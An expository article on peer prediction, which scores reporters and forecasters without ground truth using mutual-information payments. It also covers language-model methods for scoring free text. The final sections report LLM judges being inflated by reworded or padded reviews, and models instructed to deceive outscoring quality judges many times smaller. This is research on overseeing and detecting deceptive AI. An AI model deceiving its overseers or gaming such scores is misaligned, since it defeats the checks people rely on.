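Schoenebeck and Yu's remedy is to divide the tasks into two sets, learn the reward function from one, and compute the score on the other. The expected score on the second set cannot exceed the true mutual information, however inaccurate the learned function is. On average, learning errors can lower the scores of good sources, but they can't make unrelated sources look good.

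### Choosing f

The table gives the reward and the subtraction for five common measures, with the expected gain from honest forecasts in the 80% example. The gains are in different units, so a larger number doesn't mean a better measure.

| Measure | f(t) | Reward, same task | Subtraction, different tasks | Gain in the 80% example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | t ln t | 1 + ln K | K | 0.066 |
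| Total variation | distance of t from 1 | +1 if K > 1, −1 if K < 1 | same as the reward | 0.36 |
| Pearson | (t − 1)² | 2(K − 1) | K² − 1 | 0.130 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 − 1/√K | √K − 1 | 0.034 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2) | ln(2K/(1 + K)) | ln((1 + K)/2) | 0.034 |

Some authors halve total variation. The gain is then 0.18, which is the 18 points that honest reports earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme.

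The main difference between the measures is whether they reward accurate probabilities. Suppose that A and B are each right 80% of the time but state some other level of confidence in their answers:

| Confidence stated by both | Shannon | Pearson | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.066 | 0.130 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.36 |
| 99% | −0.576 | −0.231 | 0.36 |

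Total variation depends only on whether K is above or below 1, which is determined by the side of the base rate on which each forecast falls. Training with it may produce a predictor that identifies the better companies but gives meaningless probabilities for them. In terms of the theorem, f′ is a step function, so it has no inverse.

Schoenebeck and Yu describe the same weakness with two drivers who report their travel times on a route each day. After an extremely long journey, one driver knows that the pair of reports will score as unrelated whatever the other driver says, and so can report a less extreme time without lowering the score. They prove that a strictly convex f, such as t ln t, removes this possibility under some mild conditions when the number of possible signals is finite.

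With Shannon's measure, a single task can ruin the score. If A forecasts 100% success and B forecasts 0%, K is zero and the reward is minus infinity. A designer can prevent this by limiting forecasts to, say, between 1% and 99%. Total variation doesn't need this limit because its reward always stays between −1 and 1. Pearson's reward can't fall below −2, but it has a different problem when one answer is rare.

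Suppose that 1% of companies succeed and both sources always know which. Two forecasts of success then give K = 1/0.01 = 100, and Pearson's measure subtracts almost 10,000 for each pair of different companies that both succeed. Such pairs are rare, but they account for nearly all of the expected subtraction. A batch of 100 companies contains no such pair about 74% of the time. In a batch with exactly one success, the Pearson gain is 2, although the true value is 1. Shannon's measure subtracts only 100 for each pair of successes, and its gain in the same batch is 0.066, compared with a true value of 0.056.

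Shannon's measure is therefore a reasonable default if the designer wants usable probabilities and can limit extreme forecasts. The choice of measure may matter little for training. Cao and colleagues used Shannon's measure for their main experiments and report that other measures gave similar results.

If reporters give plain answers and the designer knows none of the probabilities, an exactly unbiased score requires a different measure. Aznag and colleagues prove that no useful measure has an unbiased estimator based on three or fewer tasks. With two possible answers and four or five tasks, the only useful measure that has one is Kong's determinant mutual information, up to a change of scale. It uses the determinant of the table of the two reports' joint probabilities, and this determinant is zero when the reports are unrelated.

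### Using the likelihood instead

Another way to score forecasts without the ground truth is to predict one source's report from the other's. If A forecasts 80% success and B is right 80% of the time, B will report success with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The designer can score this prediction against B's actual report with a proper scoring rule. Kong and Schoenebeck call the result the PS-gain. With the logarithmic rule, the PS-gain is the log-likelihood of B's reports given A's observations, so maximizing it is maximum likelihood estimation.

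In the 80% example, the expected log score is 0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.32 × ln 0.32 = −0.627. Predicting B's report without A would score ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is again 0.066 nats, the mutual information. The maxima of the likelihood and the Shannon gain thus differ only by a constant, which depends only on how varied B's reports are.

However, using the likelihood requires more knowledge of B. The designer needs a model of how likely each report from B is under each answer, and for any given answer, the probabilities of all possible reports must add up to 1. Without this restriction, a model that gave every report a probability of 1 would score ln 1 = 0, which is higher than the honest score of −0.627.

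Enforcing the restriction is easy if B chooses from a few labels. It is impractical if B's observation is a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 2^10,000 possible values, unless the designer has a simple formula for their probabilities. The f-mutual information gain needs only the forecasts, so it is also better for paying forecasters, who submit forecasts and not a model of everything they might have observed.

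Using a wrong model of B can be worse than using none, because it can score a useless classifier above a correct one. Cao and colleagues construct a case where source A is an item that reveals its correct label and source B is a group of 101 annotators. One annotator is always right, another tosses a coin, and the other 99 copy the coin-tosser. A standard likelihood model assumes annotators' mistakes are independent, so it counts one coin toss as 100 independent ones. Under that model, the correct classifier has an expected log-likelihood of 100 × ln 0.5 = −69 nats per item. A useless classifier that always forecasts 50% can reach −1.4, because the model can treat the coin toss as the truth.

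The f-mutual information gain avoids this error by treating all 101 annotators as one source. The item and the group must be independent given the truth, but the group's members can depend on one another. Cao and colleagues' method learns a weight for each annotator and can give the copiers a weight of zero.

They compared it with AggNet, a likelihood-based method, on photographs of cats and dogs with simulated annotators. When five annotators made independent mistakes, the two methods' image classifiers were 79.5% and 79.4% accurate. When five more annotators copied members of the first group, the gain-based classifier's accuracy fell to 78.9% and AggNet's fell to 72.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the gain-based classifier's accuracy stayed at 86.7% after the copiers were added, while AggNet's fell from 86.1% to 63.9%.

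### How much information a sample can certify

All of these scores are estimates, and a designer may want a guarantee that two sources share at least a certain amount of information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on such guarantees. The result covers any method that takes N pairs of observations, with N at least 50, and returns a lower bound on Shannon's mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the underlying distribution. At least 96% of the time, such a method will return a bound no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 18.8 nats for 1,000 pairs.

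A small sample can't distinguish a very large set of possible reports from an infinite one. If a source chose uniformly from many more than N² reports, N draws would probably all be different, just as they would be from a source with unlimited variety. But the first source's reports carry only limited information, roughly the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A method that must be right about both sources therefore can't certify more information than the first source's reports carry.

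The limit has no effect on forecasts of a few labels, because under conditional independence two sources share no more information than Y contains, which is at most 0.69 nats for two labels. The limit matters when the designer scores long reports directly. McAllester and Stratos estimated that an English sentence and its German translation share about 55 bits, or 38 nats, which would take at least 14 million sentence pairs to certify. For related news articles, they estimated 120 bits, which would take about 10¹⁷ pairs to certify.

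These figures come from a method that offers no guarantee. It trains one model to predict a text on its own and another to predict it from its partner text, then subtracts the second model's average error from the first's. On artificial data with a true value of 106 nats, this method gave 104, while the variational bound that corresponds to the Shannon gain gave 50, even after careful tuning. A low gain on complex data may therefore mean that the predictors missed most of what the sources share.

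Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, extend the limit to other choices of f. The limit still grows only with the logarithm of N for Shannon's measure, but it quickly approaches the measure's maximum value for total variation. This is one reason to use total variation for scoring text, although a high limit doesn't guarantee that a particular method will reach it.

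The drawback is that total variation barely distinguishes strong relationships from even stronger ones. If two sources always report the same one of 1,000 equally likely answers, halved total variation is 0.999. With a million answers it is 0.999999, while Shannon's measure doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in comparing language models' outputs, where total variation can saturate quickly, but KL divergence, the basis of Shannon's measure, is unbounded and sensitive to rare outputs.

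### Combining two forecasts into one

When both sources are available for a new task, the designer can combine their forecasts without any further training. Under conditional independence, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x_A, x_B) = a(y) b(y) / (P(y) K).

This is the rule from the 80% example, where K, the total used for rescaling, was 1.36. Computing the score for a pair of forecasts therefore also provides everything needed to combine them.

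The prior matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose that 10% of startups succeed and both sources forecast a 30% chance for a particular company. The rule gives 0.3 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.90 for success and 0.7 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.54 for failure. These add up to 1.44, so the combined forecast is 0.90/1.44, or 62%. Averaging the forecasts would give 30%, even though each source has separately found evidence that triples the chance of success. A designer who mistakenly used a prior of 50% would get 16%, lower than either forecast.

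In Cao and colleagues' simulations with independent annotators, combining the image classifier's forecast with the annotators' labels raised accuracy from 79.5% to 88.8% on cats and dogs, and from 86.3% to 98.1% on CIFAR-10.

The rule's accuracy depends on how well the independence assumption holds. If B had copied A's forecast of 30%, the right answer would still be 30%, but the rule would give 62%.

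## Paying reporters who may act strategically

The designer can use the ratio K both to combine two forecasts and to set the forecasters' pay. But forecasters who know how their pay is calculated may misreport to earn more. A payment rule should therefore make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that neither forecaster can earn more by misreporting while the other is honest. The equilibrium is strict if every such misreport lowers the forecaster's pay.

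Kong and Schoenebeck designed two such rules, which they call common ground mechanisms. Both rely on conditional independence and require the designer to know how common each answer is. The designer doesn't need to know how accurate the reporters are.

### Paying for one forecast

In the single-task version, A and B both forecast one company's outcome, and the designer pays each of them ln K. In the 80% example, honest reporters each earn ln 1.36 = 0.307 when they agree and ln 0.64 = −0.446 when they disagree. Their average payment is 0.066 nats, which is the mutual information between their reports.

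Suppose A exaggerates by reporting 90% instead of 80%, while B stays honest. K becomes 1.48 when they agree and 0.52 when they disagree, and A's average pay falls to 0.057. A's forecast implies a prediction of B's report. Forecasting 80% implies a 68% chance that B will agree, which is correct, while 90% implies 74%, which is too high. The payment equals the logarithmic score of this implied prediction, minus a term that A can't affect, so A does best when the prediction is correct. If the prior is stable, only the honest forecast achieves this, so the equilibrium is strict.

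There is also a dishonest equilibrium, in which both reporters always claim to be certain of success. K is then 2 and each earns ln 2 = 0.693, ten times what they earn by reporting honestly. Neither gains by lowering their forecast, since a forecast of 95% would reduce K to 1.9. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that no single-task payment can rule out this kind of equilibrium, because the reporters can always agree on an answer and pretend to know it.

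The payment is also sensitive to the base rate the designer uses. Suppose half of all companies succeed, but the designer believes 60% do. If B is honest, A earns the most by reporting 62% when it believes the chance of success is 80%, and 0% when it believes the chance is 20%. A designer who is unsure of the base rate may therefore get distorted forecasts even from reporters who don't collude.

### Paying for several forecasts

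The multi-task version pays both reporters the f-mutual information gain, which is a reward for their reports on the same task minus a term computed from their reports on different tasks. It needs at least two tasks drawn from the same distribution, and each reporter must see them in a separate random order. With this subtraction, two reporters who always claim to be certain of success lose 0.307 nats instead of earning 0.693.

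Under conditional independence, no pair of strategies earns more than honesty. Honesty is guaranteed to earn strictly more than the alternatives only when the prior is well-defined, which it isn't in the 80% example. In that example, if A reports 90% for its favoured answer and B reports 72.5% for its own, K is still 1.36 when they agree and 0.64 when they disagree, so both earn exactly what they would by being honest.

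This false pair of forecasts is an equilibrium, and the reporters could reach it without colluding. If A starts reporting 90% while B still reports 80%, both earn 0.057. B can then bring their pay back to 0.066 by understating its confidence. The designer would receive forecasts that identify the right companies but give the wrong probabilities, and could detect the error only with outside information, such as a few known outcomes.

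Kong and Schoenebeck note that in a large group, each reporter needs only one partner whose information is independent of their own given the truth. An investor could therefore use what they know about the reporters to pair people who learned about the company in different ways.

### Paying for plain answers

Some reporters can say whether a company will succeed but can't give a meaningful probability. For them, the designer can use correlated agreement, Shnayder and colleagues' extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction. It handles more than two possible answers by counting two answers as a match if they occur together on the same task more often than they would by chance. Suppose that four stars and five stars each make up 20% of each reviewer's ratings. By chance, the first reviewer would give four stars and the second five on 4% of tasks. If this happens on 6% of tasks, the pair counts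 as a match.

The payment is again the rate of matches on the same task minus the rate across different tasks. The designer must know which pairs of answers count as matches or learn this from many tasks. Reviewers can also garble their reports in some ways without losing pay. For example, if four and five stars count as matches with exactly the same ratings from the other reviewer, a reviewer who replaces every four with a five earns just as much.

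Kong's determinant mutual information needs no such knowledge. Kong introduced it in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). For two possible answers, the determinant of the joint table is the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells. In the 80% example it is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. The designer pays an amount whose average is proportional to its square:

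1. Split the tasks into two batches, each with at least as many tasks as there are possible answers.
2. In each batch, count how often each pair of answers occurs, and take the determinant of the table of counts.
3. Pay both reporters the product of the two determinants, multiplied by a fixed scale.

The determinant from each batch is on average proportional to the true determinant, so the product of the determinants from two independent batches is on average proportional to the true determinant squared. Squaring the determinant from a single batch would overpay, because random variation would make the average payment positive even for two reporters who each answered by tossing a coin.

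Garbling multiplies the true determinant by a number between −1 and 1. If A replaces half of its answers with coin tosses, the determinant falls from 0.09 to 0.045 and the average pay falls to a quarter of what it was. The factor doesn't depend on what B does, so A can't earn more by lying than by being honest, even if B lies. This property is called dominant truthfulness. The common ground mechanisms offer a weaker guarantee, because B could gain under them by responding to A's exaggeration.

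### The minimum number of tasks

Kong's payment needs four tasks when each task has two possible answers. Aznag and colleagues proved that no scheme can use fewer if, for every joint distribution of the reports, its average payment must never rise when reports are garbled and must be zero when they are unrelated.

The proof uses the fact that the average payment over k tasks is a polynomial of degree at most k in the joint probabilities. With two possible answers, the polynomial must be zero whenever the determinant is zero, so the determinant is one of its factors. The average payment can't be negative, since a reporter could always secure zero by answering at random. But the determinant changes sign when reports go from mostly matching to mostly differing, so it must appear squared, and the polynomial therefore has degree at least four.

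The squared determinant is still the only possibility with five tasks, but Aznag and colleagues found others with six. One multiplies the squared determinant by a factor that grows when either reporter gives one of the two answers more often.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment needs fewer tasks because it relies on the extra assumption that honest reports tend to match. Its average in the 80% example is 0.18, which is twice the determinant rather than the determinant's square, so its sign can change. If honest reports matched less often than chance, the average would be negative and a reporter would gain by reversing every answer.

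*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the minimum number of tasks to larger sets of answers. If both reporters choose from n answers, 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient, so five-star ratings need ten tasks. If one reporter has more possible answers than the other, that reporter's average pay must be zero under any scheme that uses a fixed number of tasks and meets the same conditions. A designer who pairs five-star ratings with yes-or-no answers therefore can't use such a scheme to motivate both reporters.

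Another problem arises when reporters can choose from more answers than the truth has values. If Y has two values and the reporters are conditionally independent, a joint table with three or more answers per reporter always has a determinant of zero. Three-level ratings might be informative about a company's success, but if "medium" is only a mixture of the evidence behind "low" and "high", the determinant payment gives everyone zero on average. When the truth is success or failure, the designer should therefore offer two answers.

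Kong offers a four-task alternative that works however many possible answers each reporter has. It pays the sum of the squared differences between the entries in the joint table and those in the table for unrelated reports. This sum is positive whenever the reports are related, and reporters can't gain by relabelling answers or answering at random. But they can sometimes gain by merging answers. In Kong's example, a reporter with three possible answers raises the average payment from 1/12 to 1/9 by always giving the first answer in place of the third.

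Aznag and colleagues get around the minimum by letting the number of tasks vary. Under one of their payments, the designer collects reports until A repeats its first answer. A gains a point if B's answers match on the first task and the task where A repeated its answer, and loses a point if B's answers match on the first two tasks. With two possible answers, this takes three tasks on average, and honest reporting earns A an average of 0.065 points in the 80% example. The designer must calculate B's payment separately. A faster version pays A more the longer A takes to repeat its first answer, so A could earn more by deliberately avoiding a repeat.

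### Patterns across tasks and finer impressions

The guarantees for the determinant payment assume that each reporter treats every task alike. A peer reviewer with a stack of papers may not, for example because they are reluctant to reject all of them. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) proves that honesty is still a best reply even for a reporter who sees all the tasks before answering, as long as the other reporters treat every task alike.

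The result fails if the other reporters answer in a pattern based on task order. Suppose two reporters always see the same evidence and the two answers are equally common. With four tasks and no rescaling, each reporter earns 1/4 on average if both answer honestly. If both ignore the evidence and answer 1, 0, 1, 0, each earns 1 every time. Showing the tasks to each reporter in a separate random order reduces the average pay for this pattern to zero.

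Reporters' impressions can also be more detailed than the answers they are allowed to give. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who each form a numerical impression of an essay. The impression is the sum of a shared component and individual noise, each with a standard normal distribution. The designer tells graders to answer "good" if their impression is above 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 believes there is only a 48% chance that another grader's is above 0.1, so if the designer pays for matching answers, this grader will answer "bad". Others just above the cut-off will do the same, which raises the effective cut-off. This repeats until everyone answers "bad" for every essay.

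Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment and the determinant payment, a cut-off can be stable, but often only one is, and which one depends on the distribution of impressions. Frongillo and colleagues suggest using correlated agreement to collect finer answers, such as low, medium and high, and then converting them to two categories. Asking for forecasts avoids the need for a cut-off.

### Surrogate scoring rules

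If the designer knows how often B is wrong, they can correct for B's errors and score A almost as if the truth were available. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, developed this method for questions with two possible answers. Suppose B is wrong with probability e whichever answer is correct. Let S be A's ordinary score if B's report is right, and S′ the score if it is wrong. The surrogate score is

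((1 − e)S − eS′)/(1 − 2e).

In the 80% example with the logarithmic rule, A's honest forecast scores 0.239 when B agrees and −2.071 when B disagrees, for an average of −0.500. A forecast of 90% averages −0.545. Both averages are exactly what A would score against the truth, so knowing B's error rate removes the false equilibrium in which A reports 90%.

The correction makes the score more variable. The standard deviation of A's score is 0.55 when A is scored against the truth and 1.08 when A is scored against B's report. If B were right only 55% of the time, the second figure would be 6.9, because the designer would divide by 0.1 instead of 0.6.

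When nobody knows the error rates, Liu and Chen estimate them by giving each task to three people. The reporters must be conditionally independent, there must be many tasks and reporters in total, and each person must have the same error rates and use the same strategy on all their tasks. One of the two answers must also be more common, and the designer must know which. The 80% example fails this last condition, but Liu and Chen suggest adding tasks with known answers to unbalance the set. Each person may need to do only one or two tasks.

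| Scheme | Reports | What the designer must know | Tasks per reporter | Main guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task common ground | Forecasts | Base rate | 1 | Honesty is the best reply to honesty |
| Multi-task common ground | Forecasts | Base rate | 2 or more | No pair of strategies beats honesty |
| Correlated agreement | Answers | Which pairs of answers match | 2 or more | No pair of strategies beats honesty |
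| Determinant payment | Answers | Number of possible answers | 2n or more | Honesty is best whatever the peer's strategy |
| Surrogate scoring, error rates known | Either | Error rates of the comparison report | 1 | Average score equals the score against the truth |
| Surrogate scoring, error rates estimated | Either | Which answer is more common | Few, but many in total | Honesty is best whatever the peers' strategies |

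### Effort and risk

A payment that rewards honesty may still be too small to make the work worthwhile. Suppose evaluating a company costs each reporter $2 in effort. A reporter who does no work can report the base rate, which makes K equal to 1 and earns nothing. To cover the effort, the designer must set the single-task payment at about $30 per nat, which means paying each reporter about $9 when they agree and charging each about $13 when they disagree.

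If the designer can't charge reporters, a flat fee of $13 per task would cover their losses. But a reporter who did no work would also receive the fee, and average pay would rise to about $15 for $2 of effort. Paying reporters their net total over many tasks is cheaper. Over 100 tasks, an honest reporter's total would be negative only about 3% of the time, so a much smaller fee would be enough.

A reporter's incentive to work also depends on what the other reporter does. Kong (2019) notes that the determinant payment keeps its guarantees when work requires effort, but they cover only the choice of what to report once the work is done. If B tosses a coin on half the tasks, A's pay for full effort falls to a quarter, and if B does no work, A earns nothing by working. It is therefore an equilibrium for neither to work, however much the payments are scaled up. Kong describes a later family of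 payments, volume mutual information, which gives the designer more freedom to strengthen the incentive to work.

With only four tasks, the determinant payment depends mostly on luck. Aznag and colleagues found that the version averaging over all ways of splitting the tasks into batches has the lowest variance. They scale this version so that the highest possible average is 1. The last column gives the probabilities for honest reporters in the 80% example.

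| Reports on four tasks | Payment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer 1 on two tasks and 0 on the other two | 8/3 | 8.0% |
| A answers 1 and B answers 0 on two tasks, and the reverse on two | 8/3 | 0.4% |
| Each of the four possible pairs occurs once | −4/3 | 7.1% |
| Anything else | 0 | 84.5% |

The payment averages 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.84. Two fixed batches give the same average but a standard deviation of 1.12. Adding tasks reduces the standard deviation most if the designer pools them. With 100 tasks, one pooled payment has a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the average of 25 separate groups of four.

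### Tests with human forecasters

Liu and Chen tested their scores on seven sets of human judgements about questions with known answers. Their scores, computed without those answers, ranked the reports in much the same order as ordinary scores that use them. On data from a large forecasting competition, their scores also came close to participants' true Brier scores, which measure the squared error of a forecast.

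Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used five such scores, including the determinant measure, correlated agreement and surrogate scoring, to find the best forecasters in 14 datasets. For each event, they kept only the forecasts of the highest-scoring people (ten people or 10% of all forecasters, whichever was larger). They then averaged these forecasts, either directly or on the log-odds scale.

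Across the datasets, the selected forecasts were consistently more accurate than those produced by four existing methods that combine everyone's forecasts without using past results. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the five scores, so a designer who only wants to identify good forecasters can use whichever score is most convenient.

Both studies scored forecasts that people had already made, so they don't show how people behave when these scores determine their pay. Liu and Chen cite earlier experiments on peer prediction in which participants reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one. A designer can check for this in a pilot by including tasks with known answers, without telling reporters which ones. If accuracy on those tasks falls while payments rise, reporters have probably found a way to earn more without being honest.

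## Scoring free text with a language model

The payments described so far need forecasts or answers from a short list. An investor who asks two analysts to write a memo about each startup gets neither. No two memos are the same, so a table counting how often each pair occurs together would be mostly zeros, with no count above one. Converting each memo to a rating would make counting possible, but would discard the analysts' reasons. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, point out that editors often rely more on the arguments in a review than on its rating.

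A language model can replace the table because it has learned from a great deal of text which statements tend to occur together. It can estimate how closely two memos are related without having seen either before.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, also change the independence assumption. They assume that two texts are independent given the task, meaning everything the writers could have learned from it, rather than given the correct answer. This is easier to satisfy. If the same misleading sales pitch fooled both analysts, their memos can still be independent given the task, though not given the company's success. But the mutual information then includes everything that both memos reveal about the task, including the pitch, so a high score shows that the analysts took in the same material and doesn't show that their conclusions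 are right.

### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo reduce the problem to a yes-or-no question. A language model, called the critic, reads two texts and decides whether they concern the same source, such as the same paper or news article. The designer computes the score as follows:

1. Collect matched pairs, in which two writers respond to the same source, and shuffled pairs, in which they respond to different ones.
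2. Show the critic each pair without revealing which kind it is, and record whether it answers "same".
3. Find the true positive rate (the share of matched pairs that get this answer) and the false positive rate (the share of shuffled pairs that do).
4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

The result is a lower bound on the halved total variation mutual information between the writers' texts. Halved total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. The answer "same" is one such event, so the critic's difference can't exceed this maximum. Robertson (2025) explains in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* that a critic reaches the maximum if it answers "same" exactly when a pair is more likely to be matched than shuffled. In the 80% example, this means answering "same" when the two reports agree, which gives a score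 of 0.18.

As an invented example, suppose the investor shows the critic 200 pairs of memos about the same company and 200 pairs about different companies. The critic answers "same" for 150 of the first group and 30 of the second, so the score is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, with a standard error of 0.04. A critic that always answered "same" would score 1 − 1 = 0. If one analyst replaced half of their memos with generic text that fits any company, those memos would add nothing to the difference, and the score would fall to about 0.30.

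By the data processing inequality, rewriting a memo without adding information cannot raise the true mutual information, but it can raise the critic's estimate if it makes an existing connection easier for the critic to detect. In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson calls the gap between the best possible critic's score and the actual critic's score the critic's regret. This gap is the most a writer can gain this way. If the best critic would score honest memos at 0.70 and the actual critic scores them at 0.60, no such rewriting can raise the score by more than 0.10.

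### Tests of the critic in ten domains

Robertson and Koyejo tested the critic on two sets of translations, seven sets of summaries and one set of reviews of machine learning papers. For each item they collected about 30 responses, nearly all from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini under different instructions. The instructions were either to work faithfully, to keep the content but use an unusual style, to distort the content, or to make minimal effort. GPT-4o-mini was also the critic, and a quality judge that chose the better of two responses.

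The critic's scores separated the faithful and stylistic responses from the distorted and low-effort ones in every domain. The gap ranged from 1.8 standard deviations on peer review to 7.2 on summaries of Reddit stories. The quality judge separated them by at least half a standard deviation in nine domains when it was given the source, but in only four when it wasn't. On peer review, it scored the distorted and low-effort reviews higher when it wasn't given the papers. But with the source, it separated the groups better than the critic did on medical texts and literary translations.

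Those gaps compare averages over many items. For single items, Robertson and Koyejo report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one faithful response and one distorted or low-effort response. Guessing gives 0.5. The critic's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77 in nine domains, but only 0.54 on peer review.

They also applied four manipulations to the Reddit summaries that changed the form of the text but kept its content. The critic's AUC then ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for the judge with the source and about 0.5 for the judge without it. Much of this advantage existed before the manipulations, when the AUC was 0.77 for the critic and 0.66 for the judge with the source. Two of the four manipulations hardly affected the judge with the source.

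All four manipulations raised the critic's average score by 0.03 to 0.11. Two inserted features derived from the source, so the responses may really have shared more information afterwards. The other two added nothing about the source, so any rise they caused came from the critic's errors.

Robertson and Koyejo concede that their guarantee covers only writers who alter their own responses without drawing on anything else. A writer could instead return to the source and copy as many specific details as possible, useful or not. This would increase the overlap with other responses and could raise the score while making the text worse. They did not test this strategy, and suggest that preventing it probably requires task-specific rules or a separate quality check.

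Comparing every pair of 30 writers in both orders takes 870 calls to the critic per item. Robertson's 2025 paper reduces the number of calls by modelling a writer's score on an item as the writer's ability minus the item's difficulty. Fitted to a third of the scores, the model produced a ranking of writers that had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from all the scores.

### Predicting one text from another

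The second method extends Miller and colleagues' idea of using one report to forecast another. Their scheme required the designer to know the probabilities in advance, and Lu and colleagues obtain them from a language model. Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) scores analyst A's memo as follows:

1. A language model rewrites both analysts' memos in a standard format, to remove differences in style.
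2. A model receives A's memo and an instruction to write another analyst's memo about the same company.
3. Instead of letting the model write freely, the designer feeds it B's actual memo and records the probability it gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word).
4. A's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

The Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, repeats the calculation without A's memo and subtracts the result. The difference estimates ln K, the payment in the single-task common ground mechanism. The subtraction doesn't change A's incentives, but it keeps A's score from depending on how long or unusual B's memo is. If A's mention of a patent dispute raises the probability that B mentions it from 1% to 50%, and B does mention it, A earns ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats.

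Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities. For these, Lu and colleagues split B's review into separate judgements and have the model rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly A's review supports or contradicts each one. They treat each rating as a gain in log probability and add them up, though they acknowledge that this isn't an accurate estimate in general.

Lu and colleagues prove that if the model's forecast of B's text is within ε nats of the true distribution, A can gain at most ε on average by misreporting while B is honest. But an average error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, more than the patent dispute was worth. The forecast's accuracy is hard to check directly because each pair of texts occurs only once. *PromptNCE* (2026) offers a benchmark of three public datasets with reference values derived from human data, and uses it to compare five ways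 of getting such estimates through prompts alone.

Unlike the critic's expected score, GEM's expected score can exceed the true mutual information. It equals the true mutual information, minus the model's error in predicting B's text from A's, plus its error in predicting B's text without A's. Suppose B's verdicts are favourable 90% of the time and unrelated to A's. The model gives a favourable verdict a 50% probability without a memo, but 90% after seeing any memo, because any memo shows that these analysts tend to be positive. Every memo then has an expected score of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats, although the true mutual information is zero.

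Comparing texts about different tasks removes this unearned gain, as it did for plain answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call such scores contrastive in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. These scores reward a text for agreeing more with a text on the same task than with a text on another task.

Both methods passed some tests. Lu and colleagues took human reviews of 300 papers from a 2020 machine learning conference and replaced some with reviews by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models. The GPT-4 reviews lowered the average GPPM score, and the GPT-3.5 reviews lowered it further.

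Xu and colleagues compared GEM's scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews. The rank correlation was 0.43, or 0.30 without the rewriting step. A GPT-4o quality judge had a higher correlation, 0.54. But on conference reviews, the judge's scores rose when the researchers had a model reword the reviews or added empty sentences, and it scored invented reviews based only on the abstract higher than real ones. GEM's scores did not rise significantly in any of these cases.

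The 2026 comparison found a similar pattern across seven datasets. Quality judges agreed best with human ratings but were easier to manipulate than scores based on mutual information. A new score that compares texts statement by statement was the most robust. In Robertson and Koyejo's tests on manipulated Reddit summaries, GPPM and a GEM-like score had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62, well below the critic's.

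### Scoring strong models with a weak one

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the same difference in log probabilities to evaluate and train AI models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. For each ordered pair of participants, a separate model, the expert, predicts the second participant's answer with and without the first's answer as input. The first participant's score is the gain in log probability of the second's answer. The expert's input also includes three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which show how the two tend to respond.

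The pseudocode for the basic version pairs each participant with itself as well as with the others. A designer who copies the method should leave out the self-pairs. An answer predicts itself almost perfectly, so including them would reward long and unusual answers.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how everyone will answer, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. Their second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when priors differ by a bounded amount, provided that the priors come from the same population and the groups of participants and experts are both large. Neither theorem covers collusion.

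The second theorem requires large groups. Suppose its two bounds on beliefs add up to 2 nats and the designer wants 95% confidence that nobody can gain more than 0.1 nats by lying. With four possible answers, the published condition requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. With free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may work. However, the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, most of which used a few participants and one expert.

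The main evaluation used three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as participants. The expert was Mistral 7B, with 7 billion. On 37,079 questions from 85 domains, the larger models generally earned higher scores. The correlation between a model's average score in a domain and its accuracy there was 0.50 overall, but it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

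Qiu and colleagues also compared honest participants with copies of the same model instructed to deceive. The scores identified deceptive participants better when the expert was much smaller than the participants, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times its size. They explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so an honest participant's answer helps it less. Quality judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

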